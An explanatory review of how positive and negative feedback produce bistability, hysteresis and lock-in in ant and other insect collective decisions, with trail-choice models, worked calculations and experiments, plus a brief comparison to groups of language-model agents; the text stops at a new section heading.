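# Positive feedback, bistability and hysteresis in insect collective failures, and the comparison with language-model agents

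## Feedback, bistability and hysteresis in an insect colony

Social insects such as ants, honeybees and termites make many decisions as colonies, including which food to collect, which path to take and where to live. No individual directs the others. Each insect responds to what it meets nearby, often another insect or a trace that another insect left, and thousands of these responses together lead the colony to one path or one nest. Biologists explain this with the theory of self-organization. Its central tenet is that simple interactions, repeated many times among the members of a group, can produce order in the whole group (Sumpter, 2005, *The principles of collective animal behaviour*). Colonies usually choose well this way, but some of their choices go wrong and stay wrong, and the theory has to explain those too.

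In a well-known experiment on the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989, *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*) gave ants one long path between nest and food, let them use it for some time, and then added a shorter path. Most of the ants kept to the long one. Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié (2012, *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*) describe such ants as "trapped" in an inferior solution. Biologists use the term lock-in when a group persists in an option after a better one has become available. In this experiment, ordinary trail-following was enough to cause it.

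### How an ant trail works

A forager that has found food leaves small amounts of pheromone, a chemical signal to other ants, on the ground as it walks home. To do this, a black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) visibly pauses for a fraction of a second, curves its abdomen and touches the tip to the ground. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) note in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* that only successful foragers do this. Ants leaving the nest tend to walk where the scent is stronger, and those that find food add their own scent on the way back. The pheromone constantly evaporates, so a trail lasts only as long as enough ants keep walking it.

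Argentine ants at a fork tend to choose the branch with more scent. When the short path opened, many crossings had already marked the long one, and the short one had no scent. An ant at the fork was therefore likely to take the long branch, which helped renew the scent there. The occasional ant that took the short branch could leave only a faint trace.

According to the models that Jeanson and colleagues review, the ants should stay on the long trail instead of switching to the short path for longer than the pheromone takes to evaporate, because they keep renewing it.

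### The ingredients of self-organization

Ant trails have all four ingredients of self-organization that Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues listed in a 1997 review: positive feedback, negative feedback, the amplification of random fluctuations, and multiple interactions among individuals.

In positive feedback, or amplification, the more individuals do something, the more likely others are to do it. Examples include trail-laying combined with trail-following, and the dances honeybees use to recruit nestmates to a food source. Positive feedback does not require a signal. The more cockroaches there are in a shelter, the less likely young cockroaches of the species *Blattella germanica* are to leave it, and this alone makes a crowd grow.

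Negative feedback weakens a behaviour as it grows. It occurs in foraging because a colony has a limited number of foragers, foragers fill up, and food runs out. Evaporation also weakens a trail, though its effect may be smaller than expected. Grüter and colleagues studied crowding, which occurs when ants arrive at a food source and cannot get near enough to feed. In their experiments with *Lasius niger*, many of the ants that could not feed at a crowded feeder went to the other one. When the first feeder was very cramped, most of the colony's foragers moved to a roomier one within about ten minutes. This species' trails persist for at least 40 to 60 minutes, so evaporation is unlikely to explain the move. In the accompanying computer simulation, foragers switched sooner when the pheromone evaporated faster, but they still switched when it did not evaporate at all.

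The fluctuations in Bonabeau and colleagues' list are noise, or random variation in individual choices, such as when ants lose the trail or take a wrong turn. According to Jeanson and colleagues, Deneubourg, who brought self-organization theory into the study of social insects in the early 1980s, argued that such errors can be useful because a lost ant may find richer food or a shorter path. There could then be a best level of error, high enough for the colony to discover alternatives. Other noise, such as differences in how much pheromone each ant deposits, doesn't lead ants to new places, but it can still make it easier for a colony to switch from its current choice.

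Multiple interactions are needed because a trace has an effect only if an insect meets it before it fades. Termites, for example, build pillars from soil pellets that carry pheromone. A pellet attracts more pellets, but if there are too few builders, the pheromone disappears before the next visit and no pillar forms. Bonabeau and colleagues point out that an increase in the number of builders is enough for pillars to appear, without any change in the builders' behaviour.

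### Symmetry breaking, bistability and hysteresis

If an experimenter gives a colony two branches of equal length, the ants choose at random at first. When a few more ants happen to take the left branch, the scent there grows slightly stronger, more ants follow it, and soon most of the traffic is on the left. This process, in which small chance differences lead a group to settle on one of two equal options, is called symmetry breaking. If the experimenter repeats the test with fresh colonies, some will settle on the right.

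Both results, mostly left and mostly right, are stable, meaning that a few stray ants do not undo them. Bistability is the existence of two stable group states under the same conditions. It may depend on a quantity such as the flow of ants out of the nest. Jeanson and colleagues describe models and experiments in which ants use both branches about equally when the flow is thin but settle on one when it is heavier. A bifurcation is a value of such a quantity at which stable states appear, vanish or change their stability.

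If a group has two possible states, its history may decide which one it is in. Argentine ants more often end up on the shorter of two branches when both are open from the start. If only the long branch is open at first, most of them stay on it after the short one opens, even though the layout is then the same. Hysteresis is the full form of this dependence on history, in which the group switches states at one value of a condition when that condition is rising and at a different value when it is falling. The ants' persistence on the long branch shows that history matters, but fully demonstrating hysteresis would require an experimenter to vary some condition in both directions.

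In *Phase transition between disordered and ordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants*, Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks (2001) found that small colonies forage in a disorganized way and larger ones forage along pheromone trails. Where ants had difficulty finding the food by searching alone, the change between the two was abrupt and showed hysteresis. In that case, over a range of colony sizes, a colony that already has a trail can maintain it, but a colony of the same size without a trail fails to start one.

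### What does not follow from positive feedback

Insects that copy one another will get stuck on something bad only if several other conditions also hold, and any of them can fail.

Positive feedback does not always produce bistability. Jeanson and colleagues simulated 26 cockroaches that could move between two identical shelters, and varied how steeply the tendency to stay rose with the number of neighbours. At a moderate setting, the insects influenced one another but the group did not gather in one shelter. With a steeper response, it gathered in one shelter in most of the thousand runs. Honeybee dances are also a form of positive feedback, but recruitment rises more nearly in proportion to the signal than it does with ant trails. A bee colony can therefore forage evenly at two identical food sources, and it can shift foragers to a better source that turns up later.

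Negative feedback can also remove bistability that amplification would otherwise produce. When Grüter and colleagues offered ants two identical feeders with one feeding hole each, the ants divided evenly between them. With nine or more holes per feeder, the ants favoured one side.

Bistability is not harmful in itself. In Pharaoh's ants, the two states are a working trail and disorganized search, and the trail is generally better for the colony. Small colonies cannot sustain a trail because they have too few ants to replace the pheromone that evaporates. A colony therefore benefits if hysteresis keeps its trail going when its numbers dip.

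Lock-in is a failure only when a better option is available. A colony that stays on one of two equal branches loses nothing and may even benefit, since several biologists have suggested that a colony concentrated on one or a few food sources can defend them more easily against competitors. Calling the choice a failure requires a measure of "better" that does not come from the group's own behaviour. Forest tent caterpillars provide an unusually clear one. A caterpillar alone strongly prefers a nutritionally balanced food to an unbalanced one, but caterpillars in a group follow the silk of those ahead and stay at whichever food they discover first. A group that finds the unbalanced food first therefore does worse than its members would alone, which is hard to explain by anything except copying.

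The evidence on ants is less consistent. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that *Lasius niger* colonies systematically select the shorter of two paths, and that U-turns contribute much more to this than trail-laying in both directions does. An ant midway along the long branch is often heading almost at right angles to its goal, and turns back. In Bonabeau and colleagues' account, the Argentine ant has no such way of switching paths. Jeanson and colleagues, however, list *Lasius niger* among the species that stayed on the long path when the short one was added later, so the two reviews give different impressions of how well U-turns can correct an early choice of the long path. Even the Argentine ant may be more flexible than its reputation suggests. Latty, Holmes and colleagues report in *Argentine ants (Linepithema humile) use adaptable transportation networks* that it can adjust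 its trail network as food quality changes.

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the problem, because they often provide unlimited access to food, which removes crowding. Grüter and colleagues cite field observations in which ants spread out over natural food sources according to each source's yield.

### Why amplification usually serves a colony well

The steep response that keeps a colony on a long path also lets it act quickly, without any ant having to visit and compare every food source. An ant that recruits by contact reaches one or a few nestmates at a time. Beckers and Goss explain in *Colony size, communication and ant foraging strategy* that an ant using a chemical trail can recruit many nestmates, and that the trail gives them the position of both the food and the nest. The largest ant societies rely on this kind of chemical communication.

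Amplification can also pick out the better option, provided that the early differences reflect quality. When a short and a long branch open together, the first ants to get home are those that took the short branch both ways. Their scent is in place before that of the ants still walking the long branch, and the next foragers follow it. Rich food has a similar advantage, because ants coming from it lay more trail. In the long-path experiment, the early difference reflected only which path the experimenters had opened first, and amplification enlarged it all the same. It seems most useful to think of the whole family of failures as the result of a process that magnifies whatever difference comes first, whether or not that difference is related to quality.

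In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) showed that the optimal strength of positive feedback for picking the best option depends on the number of options. A colony whose response suits one set of choices can therefore look irrational when a biologist presents it with another. They regard positive feedback as a heuristic that is often fast and accurate but unavoidably leads to such lapses. In a compatible evolutionary account, Bonabeau and colleagues argue that self-organized systems are not inherently adaptive, and that natural selection has kept the adaptive ones by acting on traits such as how quickly a pheromone evaporates or how readily an ant responds to it.

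### One structure behind several failures

Milling and deadlock are related to trail lock-in. In a mill, ants walk in a closed circle, each following those ahead. In a deadlock, a group stays divided between options without choosing, as a honeybee swarm may between two nest sites. The hypothesis is that all three have the same structure, in which amplification is strong and negative feedback or noise is too weak to undo the result.

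Lock-in and mills fit this hypothesis easily. Deadlock fits less well, since the group has not concentrated on one option. The hypothesis can still cover deadlock if each half of the swarm maintains its own support and nothing reduces it. Jeanson and colleagues describe a model of honeybee swarms in which scouts give a stop signal to scouts dancing for a rival site, which lets the swarm avoid deadlock between two equally good sites.

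But the effect of negative feedback depends on what it acts on. Stop signals help to break a tie by weakening the rival option, while crowding tends to create a tie by weakening whichever option is ahead. *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making* (Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which a group above a critical size focuses on one feeding site, but a very large group divides evenly again because a negative feedback regulates the flow toward the sites. "Too little negative feedback" is therefore at best a first approximation, since a group can have plenty of negative feedback of the wrong kind.

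The same structure may exist among language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to read a situation and choose what to say or do. When several agents work together, each reads what others have written, and that text could act much like a trail. Agreement or repetition among the agents would not be enough to show this. Three kinds of evidence would count, for both insects and programs.

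One sign is that, over many separate runs with two identical options, a group with strong amplification should end up mostly on one option in some runs and mostly on the other in the rest, with few even splits. The options must be identical, because members who each prefer the same option will agree without any amplification. When Jeanson and colleagues made one simulated shelter ten times as attractive as the other, nearly all the cockroaches gathered there even with their responses to one another switched off. Copies of a single language model that happen to favour the same answer would likewise agree without influencing one another. The runs must also be independent. Grüter and colleagues covered their apparatus in printer paper and replaced the paper after every trial, so that no ant met an old trail. Agents would need to start each run without the text of earlier runs.

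A threshold is further evidence of positive feedback. As group size or the strength of copying increases, the group should go from an even division to a clear choice over a narrow range. Other sources of order lack this threshold. Termites build the chamber around their queen by following the scent that spreads from her body, and Bonabeau and colleagues note that this process needs no critical number of workers and has no alternative stable states. However, a single negative result proves little, because the group may be too small to show the effect. Groups of 50 cockroaches fed equally at two food sources, while in groups of 200 the majority fed at one.

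To test for dependence on history, an experimenter brings groups to the same final conditions from different starting points, or raises a condition and lowers it again, and checks whether the groups end in different states. It is hard to tell a state that renews itself from one that is fading slowly. A *Lasius niger* trail can outlast the traffic that made it by most of an hour, so ants that still follow it after twenty minutes may only be following old pheromone. The experimenter therefore has to keep observing until the old traces would have faded without renewal.

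## Mathematical models of how a colony becomes trapped

A trail lasts when the ants that follow it lay scent as fast as it evaporates. Around 1990, Deneubourg and colleagues wrote equations for this balance in a colony whose path forks into two branches, and many later models use versions of those equations. Theirs is a mean-field model, in which each individual responds to the average state of the group, here the amount of scent on each branch. The model leaves out where each ant is, what it remembers and how it differs from the others.

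### The ant choice rule

Let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. An ant at the fork takes branch 1 with probability

p₁ = (k + c₁)ⁿ / [(k + c₁)ⁿ + (k + c₂)ⁿ]

and otherwise takes branch 2. The constant k stands for the attractiveness of a branch without any scent. If k is large, a little pheromone hardly matters. The amplification exponent, n, says how steeply preference rises with trail strength. Take k = 6, with 10 units of pheromone on one branch and 2 on the other, so that the first branch has twice the total attractiveness (16 against 8). With n = 1, 67% of ants take it. With n = 2 the figure is 80%, and with n = 3 it is 89%.

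Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *The Trail Less Traveled*, cite experimental estimates of n = 2 for both the Argentine ant and the black garden ant, with k = 20 for the Argentine ant and k = 6 for the garden ant. They warn that such values may partly reflect test conditions, such as the surface the ants walked on. Honeybee recruitment is closer to n = 1, because a bee does not compare dancers advertising different food patches.

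The second half of the model describes the scent. The amount on a branch rises with the traffic it receives and falls by evaporation:

change in c₁ per minute = (deposit per ant) × (ants per minute) × p₁ − ρc₁

where ρ is the fraction that evaporates per minute. The teaching page *ant foraging explorer* gives an equation of this form with random fluctuations added, and credits it to Dussutour and colleagues (2009).

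The number S combines deposit, traffic and evaporation into the amount of pheromone a branch would hold in a steady state if every ant used it. If each ant leaves one unit, two ants pass per minute and 10% of the pheromone evaporates per minute, then S = 1 × 2 / 0.1 = 20. In a steady state, each branch holds S times its share of the ants, so the amounts on the two branches add up to S.

### When the even split breaks down

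An even split, with S/2 on each branch, is always a steady state, but it may not be a stable one. To test it, move a small amount of pheromone, δ, from branch 2 to branch 1. The choice rule then sends an extra share of ants, about nδ/(2k + S), down branch 1. Those extra ants can maintain S times that much extra pheromone. If what they maintain is less than δ, the difference fades. If it is more than δ, the difference grows, and this happens when nS > 2k + S, or

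S > 2k / (n − 1).

With n = 1, the extra ants maintain only δS/(2k + S), which is less than δ whenever k > 0, so the even split is stable however busy the trail is. In this model, positive feedback produces bistability only if the response is steeper than proportional.

With n = 2 and k = 6, the threshold is S = 12. When n = 2, the amounts of pheromone on the two branches in an uneven state multiply to k². At S = 20 they must add up to 20 and multiply to 36, so one branch holds 18 units and the other 2. This split satisfies the choice rule, because (6 + 18)² is nine times (6 + 2)², so 90% of ants take the stronger branch, and 90% of 20 is 18. Either branch can be the strong one, so the colony is bistable.

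Evaporation is the only negative feedback in this model, and it acts through S. Doubling the evaporation rate halves S from 20 to 10, which is below the threshold, so the colony goes back to using both branches equally. The model leaves out crowding at the food, so it cannot produce the change from one trail to two that the review *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes for busy colonies with crowded food sources.

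Lanan and colleagues tested the effect of the choice rule by simulating individual ants foraging at four identical food sources. They measured asymmetry on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (all ants at one source). With k, the trails' built-in attractiveness, set to 0, the median asymmetry was 0.034 when the exponent n was 1 and 0.604 when n was 2. With n still at 2, raising k to 20 reduced the median to 0.026. At low forager numbers, there was too little pheromone to matter beside such a high k, so the ants' response was nearly linear despite the higher exponent.

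In the same simulations, adding foragers increased asymmetry when k was 2 or 20, as expected from the threshold, but decreased it when k was zero. With the linear rule, small groups could be quite lopsided, while large ones were nearly even. This is probably because chance can keep small groups lopsided even without a steep response.

### Opening a better branch late

Now suppose only one branch has been open, and it holds its full 20 units of scent when a second branch opens. The new branch leads to richer food, so returning ants lay more scent on it and its S is 24, which is 20% higher. But it starts with no scent, so the share of ants at the fork that still take the old branch is (6 + 20)² / ((6 + 20)² + 6²), or 95%.

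The few ants that take the new branch mark it with pheromone, and the old branch loses some traffic. The traffic settles with about 86% of ants on the old branch, which holds 17.2 units of pheromone against 3.4 on the new one. If both branches had been open from the start, about 94% of ants would have ended up on the better one.

If the new branch has S = 26, no steady state with a majority on the old branch remains, and ants shift to the new branch until about 95% of them use it. Integrating the equations shows that the new branch takes about 30 mean pheromone lifetimes to attract half the ants. If 10% of the pheromone evaporates per minute, the mean lifetime is ten minutes, so reaching half takes around five hours. An experimenter who stopped watching after two hours would record the colony as trapped, although it was still switching. With S = 30, the time to reach half falls to about eleven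 lifetimes, or a little under two hours.

The full hysteresis loop appears when the old branch is held at S = 20 and the new branch's S changes slowly. While the new branch's S is below about 17.4, the colony has only one stable state, with most ants on the old branch. As S rises, most ants stay there, and the old branch's share of the traffic falls gradually to about 81%. At S ≈ 25.0 this state disappears and the old branch's share drops to about 5%. If S then falls, most ants stay on the new branch even after S passes 20, where the two branches are equally good. At S ≈ 17.4, the new branch's share drops from about 76% to 9%. Between 17.4 and 25, both states are stable, and the colony's state depends on its history.

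The advantage that a late branch needs depends strongly on how much scent the first one holds. Repeating the calculation for other values of S, still with n = 2 and k = 6, gives these figures:

| S of the old branch | Share of ants on it if the new branch is equally good | S at which the new branch takes over | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 12 | none |
| 15 | 80% | 16.0 | 7% |
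| 20 | 90% | 25.0 | 25% |
| 30 | 96% | 50.0 | 67% |
| 40 | 98% | 83.7 | 109% |

Doubling the flow of ants doubles S on both branches without changing their relative quality, yet it raises the advantage the new branch needs from 25% to 109%. A busier colony is thus much harder to move, even though each ant follows the same rule. A higher exponent has a comparable effect. With n = 3 and S = 20 on the old branch, the new branch would need an S of about 68 instead of 25. This agrees with Grüter and colleagues' explanation that many mass-recruiting species switch poorly to better food because recruits respond to pheromone in a strongly nonlinear way.

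### Which ants have to lay the scent

The model assumes that ants mark the branch they choose. Manoj and Prasath (2026), in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*, drop that assumption and start from an optimization problem instead of a choice rule. Each simulated ant minimizes a penalty on movement, and outbound ants also gain a reward for being where returning ants are. From this they derive a quantity that spreads, builds up with traffic and decays much as pheromone does. Its evaporation rate is the rate at which ants discount future rewards.

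In their model, an ant that reaches the food by one branch may go home by the other. If only returning ants lay scent, the feedback loop is open, because outbound ants follow the returning ones but do not affect where the returning ones walk. With branches of equal length, the even split is the steady state at every colony size. When the branches differ in length, the shorter one always gets more traffic and the colony does not become trapped.

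When outbound ants also lay scent, at a rate at least about 0.9 times that of returning ants, they complete the feedback loop and the colony commits to one of two equal branches. In the main example, about 80% of outbound traffic ends up on that branch. Lanan and colleagues also let only returning ants lay scent and still found symmetry breaking, but in their simulation each ant marked the trail she had used. Symmetry breaking depends on an ant's choice influencing the ants that choose after her, which can happen on either leg of the trip.

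Manoj and Prasath find only weak trapping. In their example, a colony that starts on the longer branch stays there only if that branch is at most about 1.5% longer. At 5% longer, the colony always selects the shorter one. They calculated this for a colony not far above the point where symmetry breaks, and a stronger trail might well widen the range, as it does in the table above. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all ants share a single threshold for how much better an alternative must be before a colony switches to it.

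### Colony size and the two ways of foraging

The model that Beekman and colleagues used for Pharaoh's ants concerns whether a trail exists at all. Let N be the number of ants in the colony and x the number on the trail. Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025), in *How many more is different?*, set out its rates, which in slightly different letters are

change in x per minute = (a + bx)(N − x) − mx / (m + x).

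An ant off the trail finds it at rate a by searching alone, and each ant already on the trail raises her rate of finding it by b. The last term is the rate at which ants lose the trail. Each ant loses it at rate m/(m + x), so she is less likely to get lost when many others keep the trail strong. The total loss never exceeds m ants per minute.

With the illustrative values a = 0.002, b = 0.0001 and m = 10, a colony of fewer than about 600 ants has only one steady state, with a handful of ants at the food. A colony of more than about 1,730 also has only one, with most of its ants on the trail. Between those sizes, both states are stable. A colony of 1,000 may have about 3 ants on the trail or about 890. The tipping point is about 76, so the trail recovers if a disturbance leaves 100 ants on it but dies out if only 50 remain. A large colony that shrinks keeps its trail until it falls to about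 600 ants, but it would then have to grow to about 1,730 to start a new one unaided.

If searching is ten times as effective (a = 0.02), the two states merge into one, and the number of ants on the trail rises smoothly with colony size. So hysteresis appears only where ants seldom find the food alone, as Beekman and colleagues also concluded. Calvert and colleagues simplify the loss term to the constant m and derive a single threshold at roughly 2√(m/b) − a/b ants. With a = 0.002 and the other values above, the threshold is about 612 ants, close to the colony size at which a trail first becomes sustainable.

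Recruitment in this model is proportional to x, with no exponent. The model is bistable because ants on the trail both recruit others and make it easier for every ant to stay on it. If each ant instead lost the trail at a fixed rate, the equation would be quadratic and would have exactly one possible steady state for any colony size.

Harvester ants can have two foraging states without a scent trail. Udiani, Pinter-Wollman and Kang (2014) modelled colonies of *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* in *Identifying robustness in the regulation of collective foraging of ant colonies*. Inactive foragers wait near the nest entrance and go out after meeting enough foragers that return with food. Foraging grows from nothing when each returning forager brings out more than one recruit on average. For some parameter values, foraging that is already under way can continue even when a lone returning forager would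 bring out fewer than one, so whether the colony forages can depend on how many ants are already out. Here too, activity supports itself in two ways, because returning foragers bring out waiting ants and also make them less likely to retire into the inner nest.

### How much tuning a transition takes

Some of these transitions require more precise conditions than others. In the table for the trail model, a colony with S = 20 on its old branch jumps to the new one if the new branch's S rises past 25, so changing one quantity is enough. The jump becomes smaller as the old branch's S decreases, and it disappears at S = 12. At that point, the colony passes continuously from an even split to a slight preference, then to a stronger one. Reaching that point requires setting two quantities, because the branches must be equal and S must be exactly 12.

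A 2025 preprint, *Tuning regimes in ant foraging dynamics depend on the existence of bistability*, uses bifurcation theory to generalise this distinction. Finding a continuous transition typically requires tuning two parameters, while finding a discontinuous one requires only one. The point where discontinuous transitions merge into a continuous one has the same mathematical properties across ant-foraging models with different mechanisms. It corresponds to the critical point of a substance such as water, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

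Finding a trapped colony should not be very surprising, because almost any increase in traffic or food quality can carry a colony across a discontinuous transition. Both states are also possible across a broad range of conditions near that transition. A colony would need much finer control to stay near a continuous transition, where small differences between options have large effects but earlier choices are not yet hard to reverse.

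The preprint also concludes that heterogeneity blurs the transitions. If ants differ in how they respond, for example, an experimenter may see a gradual change where a model of identical ants has a sharp one. The preprint further concludes that recruitment produces no bistability unless it creates a positive feedback loop. Manoj and Prasath likewise find no bistability when only returning ants mark.

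### Lopsidedness that comes from small numbers

A colony can also spend nearly all its time on one food source without a steep response and without any stable uneven state in its average behaviour. Biancalani, Dyson and McKane (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, analyse a colony that feeds at two identical sources. When two ants from different sources meet, either may recruit the other, at rate r in each direction. An ant may also switch sources spontaneously, at a much lower rate ε. If x₁ and x₂ are the fractions of ants at the two sources, the average change is

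change in x₁ = rx₁x₂ − rx₁x₂ + ε(x₂ − x₁).

The recruitment terms cancel, and the remaining terms return the colony to an even split from any starting split. A mean-field analysis therefore shows no bistability.

Small simulated colonies behave differently. With r = 1 and ε = 1/500, a colony of 250 spends long periods with nearly all its ants at one source, then shifts quickly to the other. When the colony is evenly divided, ants from different sources meet often, and each meeting is equally likely to shift the balance either way, so the split drifts randomly. Once nearly all the ants are at one source, few remain at the other to recruit them away, and the split changes little until a few ants switch on their own.

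The critical colony size is r/ε, which is 1,000 ants when r = 1 and ε = 1/1,000. At about that size, all the ants together switch spontaneously as often as one ant recruits another. A colony of 500 is then usually near one extreme or the other, a colony of 1,500 is most often near an even split, and in a colony of 1,000 all splits are about equally likely. Mendler, Falk and Drossel (2018), in *Analysis of stochastic bifurcations with phase portraits*, confirm the role of r/ε by a different method and note that very large colonies have only the even state.

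Calvert and colleagues dispute the usual description of this as bistability "induced by noise". They reach nearly the same critical size, r/ε + 1, from a small correction to the ordinary equations. The ordinary analysis looks for the value of x at which gains and losses are equal. But the peaks of the long-run distribution depend on comparing the rate of moving up from x − 1 ants to x with the rate of moving back down from x to x − 1. In a colony of N ants, where x is now the number at one source, the difference between those rates is

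(ε − r/(N − 1)) × (N + 1 − 2x).

The first factor changes sign at N = r/ε + 1, where the colony's most likely state shifts from the extremes to the middle. Calvert and colleagues conclude that small numbers are the common feature of such transitions.

The two-way recruitment model does not fit the hypothesis that a group stays stuck because noise is too weak to undo its choice. In the trail model, a colony at S = 20 stays on its branch because chance events rarely move enough ants to cross the tipping point. The two-way recruitment model has no tipping point. Chance in who recruits whom drives the colony to one side, so trying to free it by using a smaller group, where chance has a larger effect, would make the problem worse. More ants would help, and so would more spontaneous switching. Spontaneous switching is also random variation in individual choices, so "weak noise" could refer to either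 of two processes with opposite effects.

Changing colony size can distinguish the two models, because trail-based symmetry breaking needs enough traffic, while two-way recruitment needs few enough ants. The models also respond differently when one source is better. If ants recruit to source 1 slightly faster than to source 2, by an amount d, the average change in x₁ gains a term d·x₁x₂. This term favours source 1 at every split, so the better source has no threshold to overcome. With r = 1, d = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the average equation eventually puts about 99% of the ants at the better source, regardless of the starting split. A small colony may still take a while to get there, but its history does not hold it back as an established trail would.

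Because r and ε are hard to measure directly, Biancalani and colleagues propose another test, which is to record how long colonies of different sizes take to switch from one source to the other. For small colonies, the mean switching time divided by colony size should rise linearly with colony size, and the line's intercept and slope give an estimate of the critical size.

### How strong feedback should be

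Nicolis and colleagues argue that the best strength of positive feedback depends on the number of options. No single strength is therefore safe in every case, and natural selection need not favour shallow responses even if steep ones trap colonies. In the trail model with M equal branches, the even split becomes unstable when S exceeds Mk/(n − 1), so a colony with more options needs more scent or a steeper response to choose among them.

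With n = 2, k = 6 and S = 20, a colony faced with two equal branches puts 90% of its ants on one. With three equal branches, it puts about 76% on one. With four, the threshold for S rises to 24, so the scent is spread too thinly for any branch to get ahead, and each gets a quarter of the ants. Raising n to 3 would lower the four-branch threshold to 12 and restore the colony's ability to choose. But with n = 3 and only two branches, a branch added later must be more than three times as good as the old one to take over most of the traffic.

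A response that works well with many options therefore locks the colony into a choice too firmly when there are few. A colony could avoid some of this problem if its ants changed how much they mark, or how they respond, as conditions changed. In *Balancing organization and flexibility in foraging dynamics*, Tabone, Ermentrout and Doiron describe the same conflict in colonies whose food supply changes, where the mechanisms that organize activity often oppose those that keep it flexible.

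These numbers depend on equal branches and mean-field assumptions, so they are weak evidence about what value of n would be best for a real species. They do show that a biologist cannot judge from one two-branch experiment whether a response is too steep, because that also depends on how many food sources a colony usually has to choose from and how often better ones appear.

### Delays and oscillation

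Feedback can also make a colony oscillate instead of settling into a steady state. *Delay-Induced Hopf Bifurcation and Entropy-Based Distributional Uncertainty* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2026) models a single trail on which pheromone raises the rate at which foragers return to the nest, but only after a delay. Returning foragers lay more pheromone, which creates positive feedback. Evaporation and a limit on how strongly ants can respond counteract it. When the delay is short, foraging settles to a steady level. Beyond a critical delay, that level becomes unstable and foraging rises and falls in a regular cycle, a change called a Hopf bifurcation. In the simulations, the length of the delay mainly determined whether the colony oscillated, while the amount of noise mainly affected how widely the size of the swings varied.

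A simpler equation shows why delay can do this. Suppose negative feedback corrects a colony's departure from its steady level at a rate g, but responds to the colony's state T minutes earlier. The correction can then continue after the colony has returned to its steady level, pushing it past that level. If g × T is greater than π/2 (about 1.57), each swing is larger than the last until some limit stops the growth.

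Delay in the copying itself does not make the two-branch trail model oscillate. At S = 20, with 18 units of scent on one branch and 2 on the other, moving one unit to the branch with less scent attracts only enough extra ants to maintain about 0.66 of that unit. Each round of copying returns less than the one before, so the disturbance dies away even if the ants respond late. A slow response to scent would therefore not free a trapped colony. To oscillate, a colony needs an opposing process that is strong enough and late enough to overshoot, which the trail model lacks.

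Delayed feedback can make a colony alternate between food sources with a typical period. Small colonies with two-way recruitment also alternate, but at irregular times, because each move waits for a chance run of individuals switching. Seeing a colony move to another source and back is therefore not enough to identify the cause, though a record of many such moves could be. A colony that alternates for either reason is not locked in to one source.

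## Experiments with ant trails

In the model for Pharaoh's ants, a colony of intermediate size can maintain a trail that it could not have started on its own. Beekman and colleagues tested this on live colonies, and their experiment comes closer than most to a direct test of hysteresis. Other trail experiments test a smaller part of the theory, such as whether ants stay with a poor option or what makes them leave it.

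### Colony size and trails in Pharaoh's ants

*Phase Transitions in Insect Populations* (Myers, 2006) describes second-hand an experiment by Beekman and colleagues. The nest box stood inside a larger plastic box, and the ants could walk to a feeder of sugar solution 50 cm away. Beekman and colleagues varied the number of ants in the colony and counted those at the feeder at fixed intervals. They also counted ants with no feeder in place, to estimate how often ants reached that spot by chance. In colonies of fewer than about 600 ants, the number at the feeder did not rise. In larger colonies it rose on average, although some still formed no trail.

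This looks like a blurred threshold, and Myers considers two explanations for the mixed results in colonies of more than 600 ants. These colonies may have been in the range where both states are stable, so that a trail formed only if enough ants happened to find the food early. Or they may have differed in the share of their ants that foraged. A colony of 700 with an unusually high share of foragers would behave like a larger colony, so the scatter could be explained without a second stable state.

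Beekman and colleagues also tested whether a colony's foraging depended on its history. They kept the feeder right beside the nest of colonies of 300 and 700 ants until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it to the usual 50 cm. After that, conditions were the same as for colonies that had to find the distant feeder unaided. The colonies of 300 showed no significant increase in ants at the feeder even with this help. In the colonies of 700, Myers reports an average increase of 4.6 ± 3.3 ants with the assisted start and 2.6 ± 3.3 without it.

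The colonies of 700 probably had enough ants to renew a trail once it existed. Ants that have just fed might keep searching busily for a while whether or not a trail exists, and that alone could bring more of them to the distant feeder. This explanation is less likely because the colonies of 300 had the same head start and gained nothing lasting from it.

The effect is small, though. If 3.3 is the standard deviation between trials and the results are roughly normally distributed, a colony with an assisted start would have a larger increase than an unassisted one in only about two out of three comparisons. An experimenter would need around 43 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If the colonies were bistable, they would fall into two distinct groups, one with a trail and one without, but the averages cannot distinguish this from colonies scattered around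 a single level that the early help had raised.

The experiment did not trace a full hysteresis loop, which would require adding ants to a colony and then removing them. Including a group of much larger colonies would also have tested the model's prediction that an assisted start makes no difference at that size.

The threshold itself is better supported. *Recruitment Strategies and Colony Size in Ants* (2010) presents it as an experimental finding that Pharaoh's ants need a minimum number of workers for their trails to function. The article also notes that some ants lay chemical trails only for orientation, not to recruit nestmates, so a trail alone is not enough evidence of positive feedback.

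### Staying with the first path or the first food

The long-path experiment by Goss and colleagues is a simpler comparison of two histories. It meets the test for dependence on history, but it provides no evidence about symmetry breaking because the two paths were unequal.

Colonies can also become locked in to a poor food source. Grüter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Beckers and his co-workers gave *Lasius niger* colonies a low-quality feeder first and a high-quality one later, and the colonies were unable to switch. The ants' behaviour does not affect the quality of the food, so it is hard to dispute that the colonies failed.

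The cause is more open to dispute. Such colonies may be switching, as in the two-branch model, but too slowly to be seen in a trial of an hour or two.

Memory could also keep a colony on the same route. Ants find their way home partly by learning landmarks and by path integration, which means tracking the direction and distance they have walked. A forager that has made the same trip several times might repeat it, and a colony of such foragers would keep using the route even if no ant copied another. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by replacing the scent-marked floor of the bridge with clean paper partway through a trial. Ants that depended on the scent should then lose their preference, while ants that remembered the route should keep it.

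### Choosing between identical feeders

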